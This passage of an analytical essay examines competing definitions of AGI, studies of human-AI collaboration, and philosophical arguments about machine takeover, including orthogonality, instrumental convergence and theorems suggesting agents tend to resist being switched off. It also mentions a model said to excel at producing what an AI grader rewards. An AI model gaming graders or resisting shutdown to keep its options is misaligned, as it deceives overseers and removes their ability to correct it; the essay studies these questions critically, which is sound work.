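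Definitions of AGI use different standards. OpenAI's charter bases its definition on the work that employers pay for, Chollet bases his on learning, and Hendrycks and colleagues base theirs on the abilities of an educated adult. A machine could meet any one of these standards without meeting the others. People who choose a standard are partly deciding what machines should be good at, especially since developers train their models to do well on prominent tests. Their choice is easier to defend if they explain what the score is for.

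### Do machines have the same abilities as people?

The ten categories come from correlations among people's test scores. Psychologists group certain tests under "reasoning" because people who do well on one tend to do well on the others. Machines' scores may not correlate in the same way, in which case a model's results on a few reasoning tests would be a poor guide to its results on the rest.

There are signs that abilities that go together in people can occur separately in machines. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved over 90 percent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 but scored only 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, although Chollet regards both as tests of fluid reasoning, the ability to solve new problems. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* (2026), wondered how a model that could handle open problems in mathematics, and that OpenAI credited with carrying out part of another model's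 training, could lose at games that most people pick up quickly. Some of the gap came from the setup, and some from a scoring rule that squares every shortfall. But even the 38.3 percent that the model reached with its reasoning preserved would be surprisingly low for a person with those talents. Cognizant's tiny model can solve grid puzzles and do nothing else, which is not true of any person.

Newer and larger models tend to beat older and smaller ones on almost every test, so their scores correlate and a common factor would be easy to find. It would be hard to interpret, though, because abilities could improve together without having anything in common. Among schoolchildren of all ages, tall children know more words than short ones, but only because height and vocabulary both increase with age. Likewise, models' mathematics and knowledge of law might improve together from year to year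 only because developers spend more on training each new model.

To find out whether the human categories apply, researchers would have to compare models of about the same date and size. If models that did unusually well on one reasoning test also did unusually well on the others, but less well on tests of knowledge or hearing, that would be some reason to treat reasoning as a single ability in machines. Even then, as with people, the correlations wouldn't show what caused them. If the tests didn't group together, the AGI score would still be a usable index of ten things that people care about, but a high score for "reasoning" would be little help in predicting how a model would do on problems outside the battery.

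### Moving the goalposts

Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, observed that every time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics replied "that's not thinking". This habit is known as the AI effect. If a task stops counting as a sign of intelligence as soon as a machine can do it, then "machines are not intelligent" is true by definition, whatever machines achieve. "A superintelligence would defeat us" is also true by definition if superintelligence is defined by dominance.

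Chollet partly defends the critics. In his view, the intelligence behind a chess program belongs to the researchers who wrote it, and people who talk about the AI effect confuse that intelligence with the program it produced. Chess is still a good sign of intelligence in people because they have to learn it, but it stopped being a valid test for machines once programmers could produce good chess without general learning. The critics who gave it up as a test were responding to that discovery.

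But anyone can say this about any test after a machine has passed it, so the claim that a test was invalid needs evidence. The best evidence is a second test of the same ability. Claude Opus 5, released after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, scored twenty times as high on it as its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The Decoder compares this with the results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where Opus 5 improved far less. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of that type, although the Witness results cannot show what data Anthropic used. An equally large gain on Witness would have made the case for dismissing the ARC score much weaker.

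ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test whether a system can work out an aim that nobody has stated. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with OpenAI's settings, yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that in everyday use the model has great difficulty working out what its user wants. This is one reviewer's judgment, though he says most users' feedback supports it. The difficulty may reflect the model's motives more than its ability, since he also describes it as very good at producing what an AI grader will reward. Still, the finding suggests that working out a game's aim and working out a person's aim are separate skills in machines.

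Critics who took a score below 1 percent as evidence against general intelligence must also accept a score near 100 percent as some evidence for it. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has general intelligence. The critic is sure that a model with general intelligence would pass the test, and gives a model without it a 30 percent chance of passing. After a pass, the chance that the new model has general intelligence is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3), or about 27 percent. The critic can reasonably go on doubting, as Donkers said, but can't deny that the pass is evidence. A critic who decides that the test was worthless all along must also withdraw any conclusions drawn from earlier failures.

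The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI, met this standard on the day the GPT-6 Astra results came out. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the ARC result impressive but not proof of AGI, and predicted many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Researchers can check that prediction, but to make it more precise he would have to name the tasks and say how well a person does on them.

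ARC Prize is already working on a replacement, ARC-AGI-4. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch it in early 2027 and wants it to cover tasks that require genuinely new ideas. A new test doesn't raise the standard for AGI if the definition stays the same and ordinary people can pass the test, although ARC Prize's description of the gap between AI and people as "definitionally a moving target" in its technical paper sounds like the AI effect turned into a policy. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation recruited members of the public and threw out games that fewer than two in ten could finish. If it drops that rule because too few people can invent things on demand, it will be comparing machines with inventors instead of with ordinary people.

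## People and machines working together

An IQ test, a Turing test or an ARC game scores one person or one machine at a time, and people who claim that a more intelligent machine would defeat us treat the two as opponents. In an older tradition in computing, intelligence is something people and machines can produce together. In 1957 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent the hours he set aside for technical thinking. He spent about 85 percent of them getting ready to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He once spent several hours putting the results of six speech experiments into comparable form, and then saw the answer within seconds.

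*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposes giving preparatory work to computers. People would set the goals, ask the questions, suggest hypotheses and judge the results, while computers would calculate, simulate and retrieve. Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology. A fig tree needs a particular insect to pollinate it, and the insect's larvae feed inside the tree's ovary, so neither can reproduce without the other. He distinguished symbiosis from automated systems in which people do only the jobs engineers have failed to automate.

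Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary, and conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future. A study group working on Air Force problems had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he said the fifteen might be ten or five hundred.

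### Whose intelligence it is

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) describes a working mind as a trained person together with their tools, language and methods. He imagined a typewriter that could copy passages from old drafts. Its user would save some typing, but would also start to write differently, putting down thoughts in any order and rearranging them later, and could then handle more complicated arguments. Engelbart wrote that the intelligence amplified by better tools belongs to the whole system, and he did not think the tools raised anyone's native intelligence.

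Legg and Hutter drew the boundary around the agent's way of choosing actions and counted everything else as part of its environment. Engelbart's boundary suits an employer better, since staff will have computers at their desks. But it brings back the problem of the rich man, whose ten billion dollars would buy excellent tools and assistants, so someone still has to decide which tools count.

The British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a different future in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which begins by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left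 human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. When the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quotes this passage, he includes Good's condition, which many people leave out, that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to control it.

The first step of Good's argument is true by definition, since a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task also surpasses them at designing machines. The intelligence explosion he predicted does not follow from the definition, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Good also compared his machine with one person at a time, whereas on Engelbart's view its real competitors would be large groups of engineers already using the best earlier machines.

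In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, Pearce (2020) calls the two best-known forecasts "fusion" and "replacement". In fusion, which he associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, people merge with AI through brain implants and eventually copy their minds onto computers. In replacement, which he associates with Good and Yudkowsky, machines improve themselves so fast that people become irrelevant. In Licklider's partnership, the person and the computer remain separate and need each other, so it fits neither forecast. After a complete fusion, "a more intelligent machine would defeat us" would be hard to interpret, because "us" and the machine would no longer be separate.

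### Worse than the better of the two

Licklider expected a person with a computer to think much more effectively than a person alone. Researchers have since tested this and the stronger claim that the pair does better than the computer alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so the machines were much weaker than today's.

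The results below are in Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. A positive number means the pair did better than what it is compared with.

| Human-AI pairs compared with | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, when creating text, images or other content | +0.19 |
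| The better of the two, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where AI was better alone | −0.54 |

AI therefore helped people, but on average the stronger of the two would have done better alone. The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, though the difference between creative tasks and choices is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to share, because a person can supply the idea for a picture and leave the routine detail to the machine. In most of the other experiments, the person and the machine each answered the whole question, and the person then made the final choice. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance.

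### Knowing when to defer

The pairs' results depended heavily on whether people knew when to trust the machine. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55 percent of the time alone, the AI system was right 73 percent of the time, and together they were right 69 percent of the time. When people classified pictures of birds, they were right 81 percent of the time alone and the AI system was right 73 percent of the time, but together they reached 90 percent.

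We can estimate how well people chose between their own answer and the machine's if we assume that the two made unrelated mistakes and that the pair was right whenever both were. With the hotel reviews, both would have been right in about 40 percent of cases, and only one would have been right in about 48 percent. To reach 69 percent accuracy overall, people must have picked the right answer in about 60 percent of the cases where only one was right. If they had always sided with the machine, they would have been right in 69 percent of those cases. With the birds, people must have picked the right answer in about 86 percent of such cases, compared with 61 percent if they had always trusted themselves.

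*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites a proof that a human-machine pair generally cannot outperform its better member if it combines their answers using only each one's overall accuracy. Someone who knows only that the machine is right more often should follow it every time. To do better than the machine, they need some sign of who is right in a particular case.

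People can also misjudge what the machine's advice adds. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, a 2026 working paper, separates the value of the information the AI system adds from the harm people do by using it badly. A doctor and a program that analyze the same X-ray share much of their evidence, so a doctor who treats the program's agreement as an independent second opinion will become too confident.

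Practice might teach people when to defer, but most of the experiments gave them little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions where participants learned whether their answers were right. When participants received both this feedback and explanations of the AI system's advice, pairs outperformed the stronger partner by about 0.3 standard deviations, though the true figure could be zero. When they received explanations without feedback, pairs did worse than the stronger partner by about 0.31. Explanations can make bad advice persuasive, and people cannot discover that they were misled if they never learn the right answer.

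None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. But the reanalysis weakens one reading of the 2024 result, that people are simply bad at working with machines. A participant who answers about thirty questions in one session without seeing any results is in a very different position from a doctor who has used the same program for years and learned what happened to her patients.

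### A separate skill

If people differ in how well they work with a machine, a test they take alone may not show it. To measure this, Riedl and Weidmann gave 667 people questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2025). Participants answered some alone and some with help from a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. According to Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?*, working alone, people got about 56 percent right, GPT-4o 71 percent and Llama 39 percent.

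GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama by 23. Adding these gains to people's solo score of 56% suggests that people working with either chatbot did better than both chatbots alone, although the sums are rough because Riedl and Weidmann adjusted the gains for people's ability and the difficulty of the questions. The chatbots' solo scores differed by 32 points but the gains they produced differed by only 6, so someone choosing a chatbot by its solo score would have greatly overestimated how much the choice mattered to these users.

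This result looks better for pairs than the meta-analysis does, since GPT-4o was stronger than the people it helped. That is possibly because a chatbot can answer follow-up questions, whereas many earlier systems gave a single recommendation. One experiment with exam-style questions isn't enough to show that the older pattern has disappeared. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies published up to October 2025 and also found that most of them reported benefits for teams. But the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

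Riedl and Weidmann used a statistical model in which the chance of a correct answer depends on a person's ability and the question's difficulty. They estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, report that the evidence for two distinct abilities was about five times its standard error, so it was very unlikely to be due to chance. The two abilities can still be related, as people who did well alone also tended to do best with a chatbot, although weaker participants gained more.

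People who were better at working out what others know and think did better when they worked with the chatbots, but not when they worked alone. Some participants typed "Help me answer this question" without including the question. Others told the chatbot that they were bad at mathematics and asked for an explanation suited to a twelve-year-old. The link between this ability and success with the chatbots partly supports Pearce's complaint that IQ tests miss the ability to take another's perspective. It also shows that researchers can study that ability without settling anything about consciousness.

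Participants came to the study with their own social skills, so something else, such as patience, might explain both the careful messages and the better results. Riedl and Weidmann also found that the quality of the chatbot's answers varied with how well the same person was taking its perspective at each moment. Differences in schooling cannot explain that variation, though changes in effort might. Riedl and Rosas add that people with a perspective-taking score of zero got no benefit from AI, but this is much less certain. The estimated effect was −0.07, with a plausible range from −0.84 to 0.70, so AI could have helped or harmed these people considerably.

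### Gains that need no loser

Sometimes a person and a machine succeed together and there is no sensible way to say which contributed more. Suppose the code to a safe is the last digit of the sum of two random digits. Ann knows one digit and a machine knows the other. Alone, each has to choose among ten equally likely codes, but together they can open the safe at once. Riedl and Rosas call this kind of information synergistic because it is available only from the two sources together.

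Riedl and Rosas argue that the chatbot experiment shows some synergy. People improved even on questions that the chatbot could not answer alone, so they were not just copying it. They also changed a wrong answer to a right one on 31 to 38 percent of the hardest questions, against 17 to 19 percent of the easiest. This second finding is weaker than it looks, because people had more wrong answers to correct on the hard questions. Riedl and Rosas also count it as synergy if the chatbot merely reminds someone of a fact they already knew. This follows from their definition, but it is a smaller achievement than solving a problem neither partner understood.

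A dominance definition that ranks two parties by who would win a contest leaves out the gains from cooperation. If a person and a machine each get twice as much of what they want by cooperating, both are better off, but either could still win a fight between them. A fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it would be equally hard to rank. The milder definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals does count these gains, since an agent that cooperates well achieves more. It still misleads if someone credits the whole result to one partner and then imagines that partner achieving it alone.

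### The shrinking human share

These gains may be temporary, and chess is the usual example. *How To Become A Centaur*, an essay on human-machine teams, points out that anyone can now run a program stronger than Deep Blue on a laptop. The year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov played a match in which both players consulted computers. People came to call such teams centaurs, after the half-human creatures of Greek myth.

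A player's contribution to a team like this can vanish without the player getting any worse. Suppose a chess player corrects half of a program's bad moves and wrongly overrules 1 percent of its good ones. If the program makes 100 bad moves in every 1,000, the player corrects 50 and spoils 9 good ones. If a better program makes only 2 bad moves, the player corrects 1 and spoils about 10. Once the program's error rate falls below about 2 percent, the team would do better if the player stopped interfering. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same reversal in their experiments, where people improved a weaker machine's performance but worsened a stronger one's.

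Skill at cooperating may not preserve the human share, because machines can cooperate with one another. Riedl and Rosas describe an experiment in which groups of ten AI agents guessed numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see each other's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Telling the agents to think about what the others might do helped them take on complementary roles and coordinate more stably.

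Unlike most work, chess has a goal that everyone knows in advance. An architect's client may not know what she wants until she sees a drawing, and even a machine that designs buildings brilliantly has to find out what that is. Users of GPT-6.2 Astra find it poor at this. But machines may improve at it, and Licklider said only that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". To measure what a person still contributes, researchers could give a machine the person's goal and compare its results with those of the person and machine working together. If the machine did just as well alone, the person would be contributing only the goal. People's problem-solving skill would then no longer be needed, and whether they continued to set the goals would depend on their authority over the machine.

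## How the definition changes the verdict on machine takeover

People who fear a machine takeover think that people could lose this authority altogether. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set out the usual argument for the fear as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
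3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk to humanity, such as a risk of extinction.

The first premise is that superintelligent machines are a real possibility and that nobody could control them. How easy each of these two claims is to support depends on how we define "superintelligent".

| A superintelligent machine is one that | Is it a realistic prospect? | Would it be out of human control? |
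|---|---|---|
| far outscores people on a list of tests | Yes, and on some tests it already exists | Needs evidence, since a score gives a machine no access to anything |
| has more universal intelligence than people | Legg and Hutter suspected that some algorithms of 2007 already matched people | Needs evidence, since success in our world adds almost nothing to the score |
| learns new skills from less experience than people need | In simple video games, GPT-6 Astra already needed about half as many moves | Needs evidence, since the definition leaves out skills the machine already has |
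| greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains | Unknown | It would outwit any one person, but perhaps not everybody together |
| can get its way against all of humanity | Unknown, and high test scores cannot settle it | Yes, by definition |

If intelligence is defined by test scores, anyone who predicts a machine takeover has to show how high scores would lead to control. Among people, high scores and control are only modestly correlated. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a benchmark score alone is little guide to a system's practical influence. A program that only writes text can have a lot of influence if people act on what it writes, and a mediocre program can do great damage if people put it in charge of something critical, such as a power grid.

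Under a dominance definition, a superintelligence is out of human control by definition, and the hard question is whether anyone will build one. Suppose Maria thinks there is a 90 percent chance that machines will soon far outscore people on every mental test, and a 10 percent chance that machines with such scores would escape human control. If no other machines could escape, she should put the chance of losing control at 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 percent. Switching to the dominance definition doesn't change that figure, because a superintelligence would certainly be out of control but the chance that anyone builds one is only 9 percent. She goes wrong only if she combines the 90 percent from the test-score definition with the certainty from the dominance definition, and concludes that people will very probably lose control.

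### One argument, two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon argue that the meaning of "intelligence" shifts in a similar way in the usual argument. In their view, the first premise is about *general* intelligence, the kind people have but more of it, as in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. The second premise, which Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, is about *instrumental* intelligence, skill at finding means to a given goal. They accept each premise in its own sense, but if the premises are about different things, the conclusion doesn't follow.

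Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using general intelligence in both premises. A machine that greatly exceeded people in virtually all domains would also exceed them at thinking about ethics. People can reconsider their goals, and even someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand might come to reject that goal. Müller and Cannon therefore see no reason to expect a superintelligence to keep a goal like that of Bostrom's imaginary paperclip maximizer, which turns the world and everyone in it into paperclips.

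Müller and Cannon cannot make the case for machine takeover work with instrumental intelligence either. Programs already play Go far better than any person and threaten nobody, because they consider only moves on the board. Such a program would become dangerous if it worked out that it can't win once somebody switches it off, or that it could win by robbing a bank to bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think these thoughts could not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go. Any line between the two kinds of thought seems arbitrary to them.

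The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replied within months, arguing in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The paperclip machine can ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To answer, it needs a standard for comparing goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. By that standard, it should nearly always keep its current goal. An exception would be if a stronger machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it switched goals, and offered it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did.

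Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from believing it. A brilliant machine can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and will conclude that the moon isn't. If the Go machine takes "killing everyone is bad" to mean that killing everyone loses it games of Go, it will reject the claim because the machine is intelligent. If it takes the sentence to mean that killing everyone breaks the Ten Commandments, it can agree and still kill everyone, since it cares only about Go.

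He concedes that this reply fails if three disputed claims in moral philosophy are all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that whoever knows them will act on them. He doubts that all three are true but can't rule it out. He also admits that his reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal. People might not be safe even if all three were true. Bostrom considered the possibility that morality requires maximizing pleasure, in which case a superintelligence might rebuild all matter, including human brains, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram.

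Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) give a simpler answer in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk. Some people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without ever going through the self-examination that Müller and Cannon describe. This seems to me the best of the replies, because those people had general intelligence by anyone's definition and the example requires no theory of ethics. Müller and Cannon could answer that a much greater intelligence would do better, but they would need evidence for that prediction about how intelligence affects motives.

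The argument also needs less than its second premise. It only requires that people are likely to build some machine whose goals conflict with their own. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that writers defend the weak claim that a brilliant and hostile machine is possible in theory, then proceed as if they had shown that one is likely. The complaint is fair, since Bostrom's thesis gives no probability for any particular goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects even the weak claim, arguing that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence always comes with values. That may be true of organisms, although evolved values have not made people especially kind to other species. Developers train language models on text and set tasks, however, and the resulting values could be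 unlike those of any animal.

Part of the dispute is over terminology. Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable instrumental machine could do very significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage. They deny only that such a machine would be a general superintelligence. Pearce's definition similarly made unconscious machines unintelligent without changing what they could do.

### The wish to dominate

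The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), accuses people who fear a takeover of confusing intelligence with motivation. He thinks people expect clever machines to be conquerors because human intelligence evolved through competition. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made much the same argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 magazine article. They argued that evolution gave people a drive to dominate because rank brings advantages in social groups, and that engineers have no need to build this drive into a machine.

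Pinker starts from the orthogonality thesis, the same premise Bostrom uses to argue that machine takeover is a danger. If intelligence doesn't fix an agent's goals, it doesn't give a machine the goal of conquering people or of helping them, so the thesis alone can't support either side.

The usual reply is that a machine can seek power without enjoying it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell remarked that a robot told to fetch the coffee can't do so if it's switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even without a survival instinct. Bales and colleagues imagine a machine whose only goal is to prove theorems. Money would help it do that, because it could hire research assistants or buy computers. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested that a machine given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis might turn the planet into computing equipment.

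Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds three claims tangled together in the reply:

- Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future, with catastrophic results.

If power means the range of goals an agent could achieve, the claim that power helps with many goals is close to a tautology. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who thinks the danger is serious, wrote that power is useful "almost by definition". The other two claims are about what agents will do, and no definition can establish them. Thorstad, a philosopher, points out that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about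 other people, fairness and the law. Anyone who predicts a takeover because power is useful also has to show that machines would care so little about such things that they would disempower everyone.

Those who expect a machine takeover point to mishaps in training. Researchers rewarded one program for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, and in a new setting with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple programs, and that language models understand what people want. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, a scenario of Russell's, and it refused and gave good moral reasons. Its answer tells us little about what a model would do, since Häggström's paperclip machine could give the same one. Thorstad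 himself notes that a system planning to disempower people would be unlikely to announce it. Still, he is right that the case for world conquest has needed a good deal of argument beyond these mishaps.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of what Thorstad doubts. He assumes a machine that always picks the option with the best expected result, and proves that there is some truth in the idea that power is useful whatever one's goals. He also proves that the idea often predicts little. Suppose a machine can have either a billion dollars or a television network. Money is better for some goals and the network for others, so we can't say which option gives more power, or which the machine will choose, without knowing its goals. The idea predicts more when near-absolute power is within reach, because an agent that can bring about any outcome can bring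 about the one it prefers. If Tarsney is right, the good behaviour of weak machines is poor evidence about strong ones, since the weak ones never had the option of near-absolute power.

### Measuring power instead

Bales and colleagues suggest replacing "intelligence" with "supercapability", meaning great ability at the particular tasks that help an agent gain power, such as developing weapons, spreading misinformation or making money on the stock market. These abilities need not have anything in common, so Hanson's doubts about a single thing called intelligence don't affect the argument. Machines of ordinary ability could also become powerful by running as a very large number of cooperating copies, or because people handed power to them, as an army might hand over control of its drones.

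Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, went further and gave power a formula. An agent's power in a given position is the best result it could achieve from there, averaged over many possible goals. (The full version leaves out the reward for the position the agent is already in, since it can't change that, and adjusts for how heavily the agent discounts the future.)

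Suppose we don't know which outcomes the agent will value, so we treat the reward of each outcome as a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If the agent can reach only one outcome, its expected reward is 1/2. If it can choose among three, it gets the highest of three random numbers. Three random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into four parts of equal average length, so the highest point is at 3/4 on average. In general, an agent with *n* options has an expected reward of *n*/(*n* + 1).

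| Outcomes the agent can choose from | Expected reward of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 |
| 9 | 9/10 |

An agent's power on this measure doesn't depend on its skill. An agent that picks at random among the three outcomes will get 1/2 on average, and a perfect chooser will get 3/4, but both have a power of 3/4 because they are in the same position. Intelligence, in the sense of choosing well, determines how much of the available reward an agent gets. Dwarkesh Patel's example of Stalin is consistent with this measure, since Stalin can have immense power on it without this implying anything about his intelligence.

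The same numbers give a reason to expect machines to resist being switched off. Suppose a machine can either shut down, which leads to a single outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is better for three-quarters of possible goals. With 999 other outcomes, it is better for 99.9 percent of them. Turner and colleagues prove a more general result. Roughly, if we take any set of rewards and rearrange them among the outcomes in every possible way, in many environments most of the resulting goals are better served by the choice that leaves more options. The proof doesn't assume that machines want to dominate, so it doesn't attribute human instincts to them.

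How much power a position has depends on which goals we count. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that if we consider only an agent that wants to be switched off, the "off" position has the most power. Legg and Hutter had the same difficulty with their reference computer. Someone must decide how much each goal counts, and the agents people build will not have goals chosen at random.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises five objections, one of which is that we can't predict what machines will do by counting their possible goals. A person who meets an old lady in the street could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. If we assigned moral values to these acts at random, helping would come out best only a quarter of the time, but we wouldn't conclude that a passer-by with ordinary decency will probably harm her. Developers choose how to train their machines,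 and Thorstad wants an argument that they will choose badly, which the count can't provide.

He illustrates the point with a place he calls Dreamland. Suppose that instead of shutting down, a machine can enter a large network of harmless states where it only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland contains 997 states and the rest of the world only 3, then by the same counting Dreamland is the better choice for 99.7 percent of goals. Defenders of the theorem could say that a clever machine would see that all the dream states are much alike, but then counting states is a bad way to predict what clever machines do. Or they could accept the result, in which case there is an easy way to make machines harmless. I can't see a good answer to this for anyone who relies on the counting alone.

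Thorstad also objects that the theorem shows at most that agents tend to keep their options open. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would gather resources at other agents' expense. Disempowering people might even close off options, he argues, because it would leave fewer agents to deal with. He calls the machines in the model "wise fools", clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to weigh reasons against doing it. The model does not represent moral understanding or motivation.

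These objections remove one argument for expecting machines to seek power, but they leave open what goals real machines will have. Bales and colleagues sensibly conclude from similar criticisms that researchers should study the goals that training is likely to produce instead of goals in general.

### Other players

Turner's measure covers only one agent. Jacob Stavrianos, working with Turner, extended it to several in an essay on the Alignment Forum. In this version, an agent's power is the best result it could get given how the others are playing, averaged over its possible goals. In a game like chess, a player's power therefore depends on the opponent's skill and not on their own. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, two beginners each have a power of 1, because each faces an opponent whom perfect play would beat, and the total is 2. When both play as well as possible, the total falls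 to 0, because neither makes mistakes that the other could exploit.

Stavrianos concludes that as agents improve, one agent's gain in power increasingly comes at another's expense. The proof covers only games in which the players' rewards always add up to the same amount, so one player can win more only if another wins less. He suspects that players who all want the same thing would not have to compete for power. Whether machines would take power from people therefore depends on how much their goals conflict, and intelligence matters mainly when there is such a conflict.

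*Defining dangerous AI* (2025) argues that the usual idea of AGI is badly suited to judging danger because it ignores how other agents change what a system can do and how it behaves. The paper instead proposes "power-intelligence", an agent's capacity to exert influence across a range of similar environments that contain other agents. It counts an AI system as dangerous if the system has a lot of power-intelligence and its relations with other agents might give it a reason to harm them. Competition could give it such a reason. A machine would have much less reason to harm people if it depended on them to run its power stations or if its abilities complemented theirs.

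This definition avoids the tautology better than most. A more power-intelligent machine would by definition have more influence over us, but it would not by definition harm us, because harm depends on a separate condition that people can examine and perhaps change. A machine that depends on people has a reason for restraint, but that dependence may not last. If the machine can build its own power stations, it loses that reason even if its goals stay the same.

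### The argument from extreme power

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, reduces the case for danger to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Neither premise mentions intelligence. The paper defines "extremely powerful" as having the kind of capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival.

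The second premise is not a tautology, even though the definition sounds like one based on dominance. For decades, governments have had weapons that could kill hundreds of millions of people, and they have not used them that way. As with other dominance definitions, most of the difficulty lies in showing that such systems will exist. Cappelen and his co-authors consider the objection that superintelligence is incoherent because minds can't be ranked on a single scale, and answer that systems of roughly human ability could threaten humanity too. The arguments Chilson and Schwitzgebel make against a single scale therefore don't apply to this version.

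They then turn the question round and ask how humanity might survive. They find four main ways:

- *Technical plateau*: scientific obstacles stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans research that would make them so.
- *Alignment*: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

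Humanity survives if any one of these four works. If each has an even chance of working after the others have failed, the risk of destruction is (1/2)⁴, or about 6 percent. To put the risk at 1 percent, someone would have to give each a chance of about 68 percent. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think that ruling out any significant risk would require unreasonable confidence.

Their framework deliberately puts the burden on optimists. The estimate also depends on how the argument is divided. Carlsmith's version has six steps: powerful machines with goals become possible; people have strong incentives to build them; safe ones prove much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive; some seek power over people; they end up disempowering everyone; and that is a catastrophe. Giving each step an even chance, out of uncertainty, yields a 1.6 percent chance of catastrophe. The same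 method yields 6 percent with the four survival stories and 25 percent with the original two premises. The machines are the same in all three calculations, so defaulting to even chances is worthless here. A meaningful estimate requires a separate argument for the probability of each step.

"Destroy" needs a definition as much as "intelligent" does. Cappelen and his co-authors count three outcomes as destruction: extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They don't count a world in which machines hold political control but leave people considerable freedom in their private lives. By their definition humanity would have survived, though many people would call that outcome a successful takeover. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a future and still give different answers about whether the machines won.

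### What to do about it

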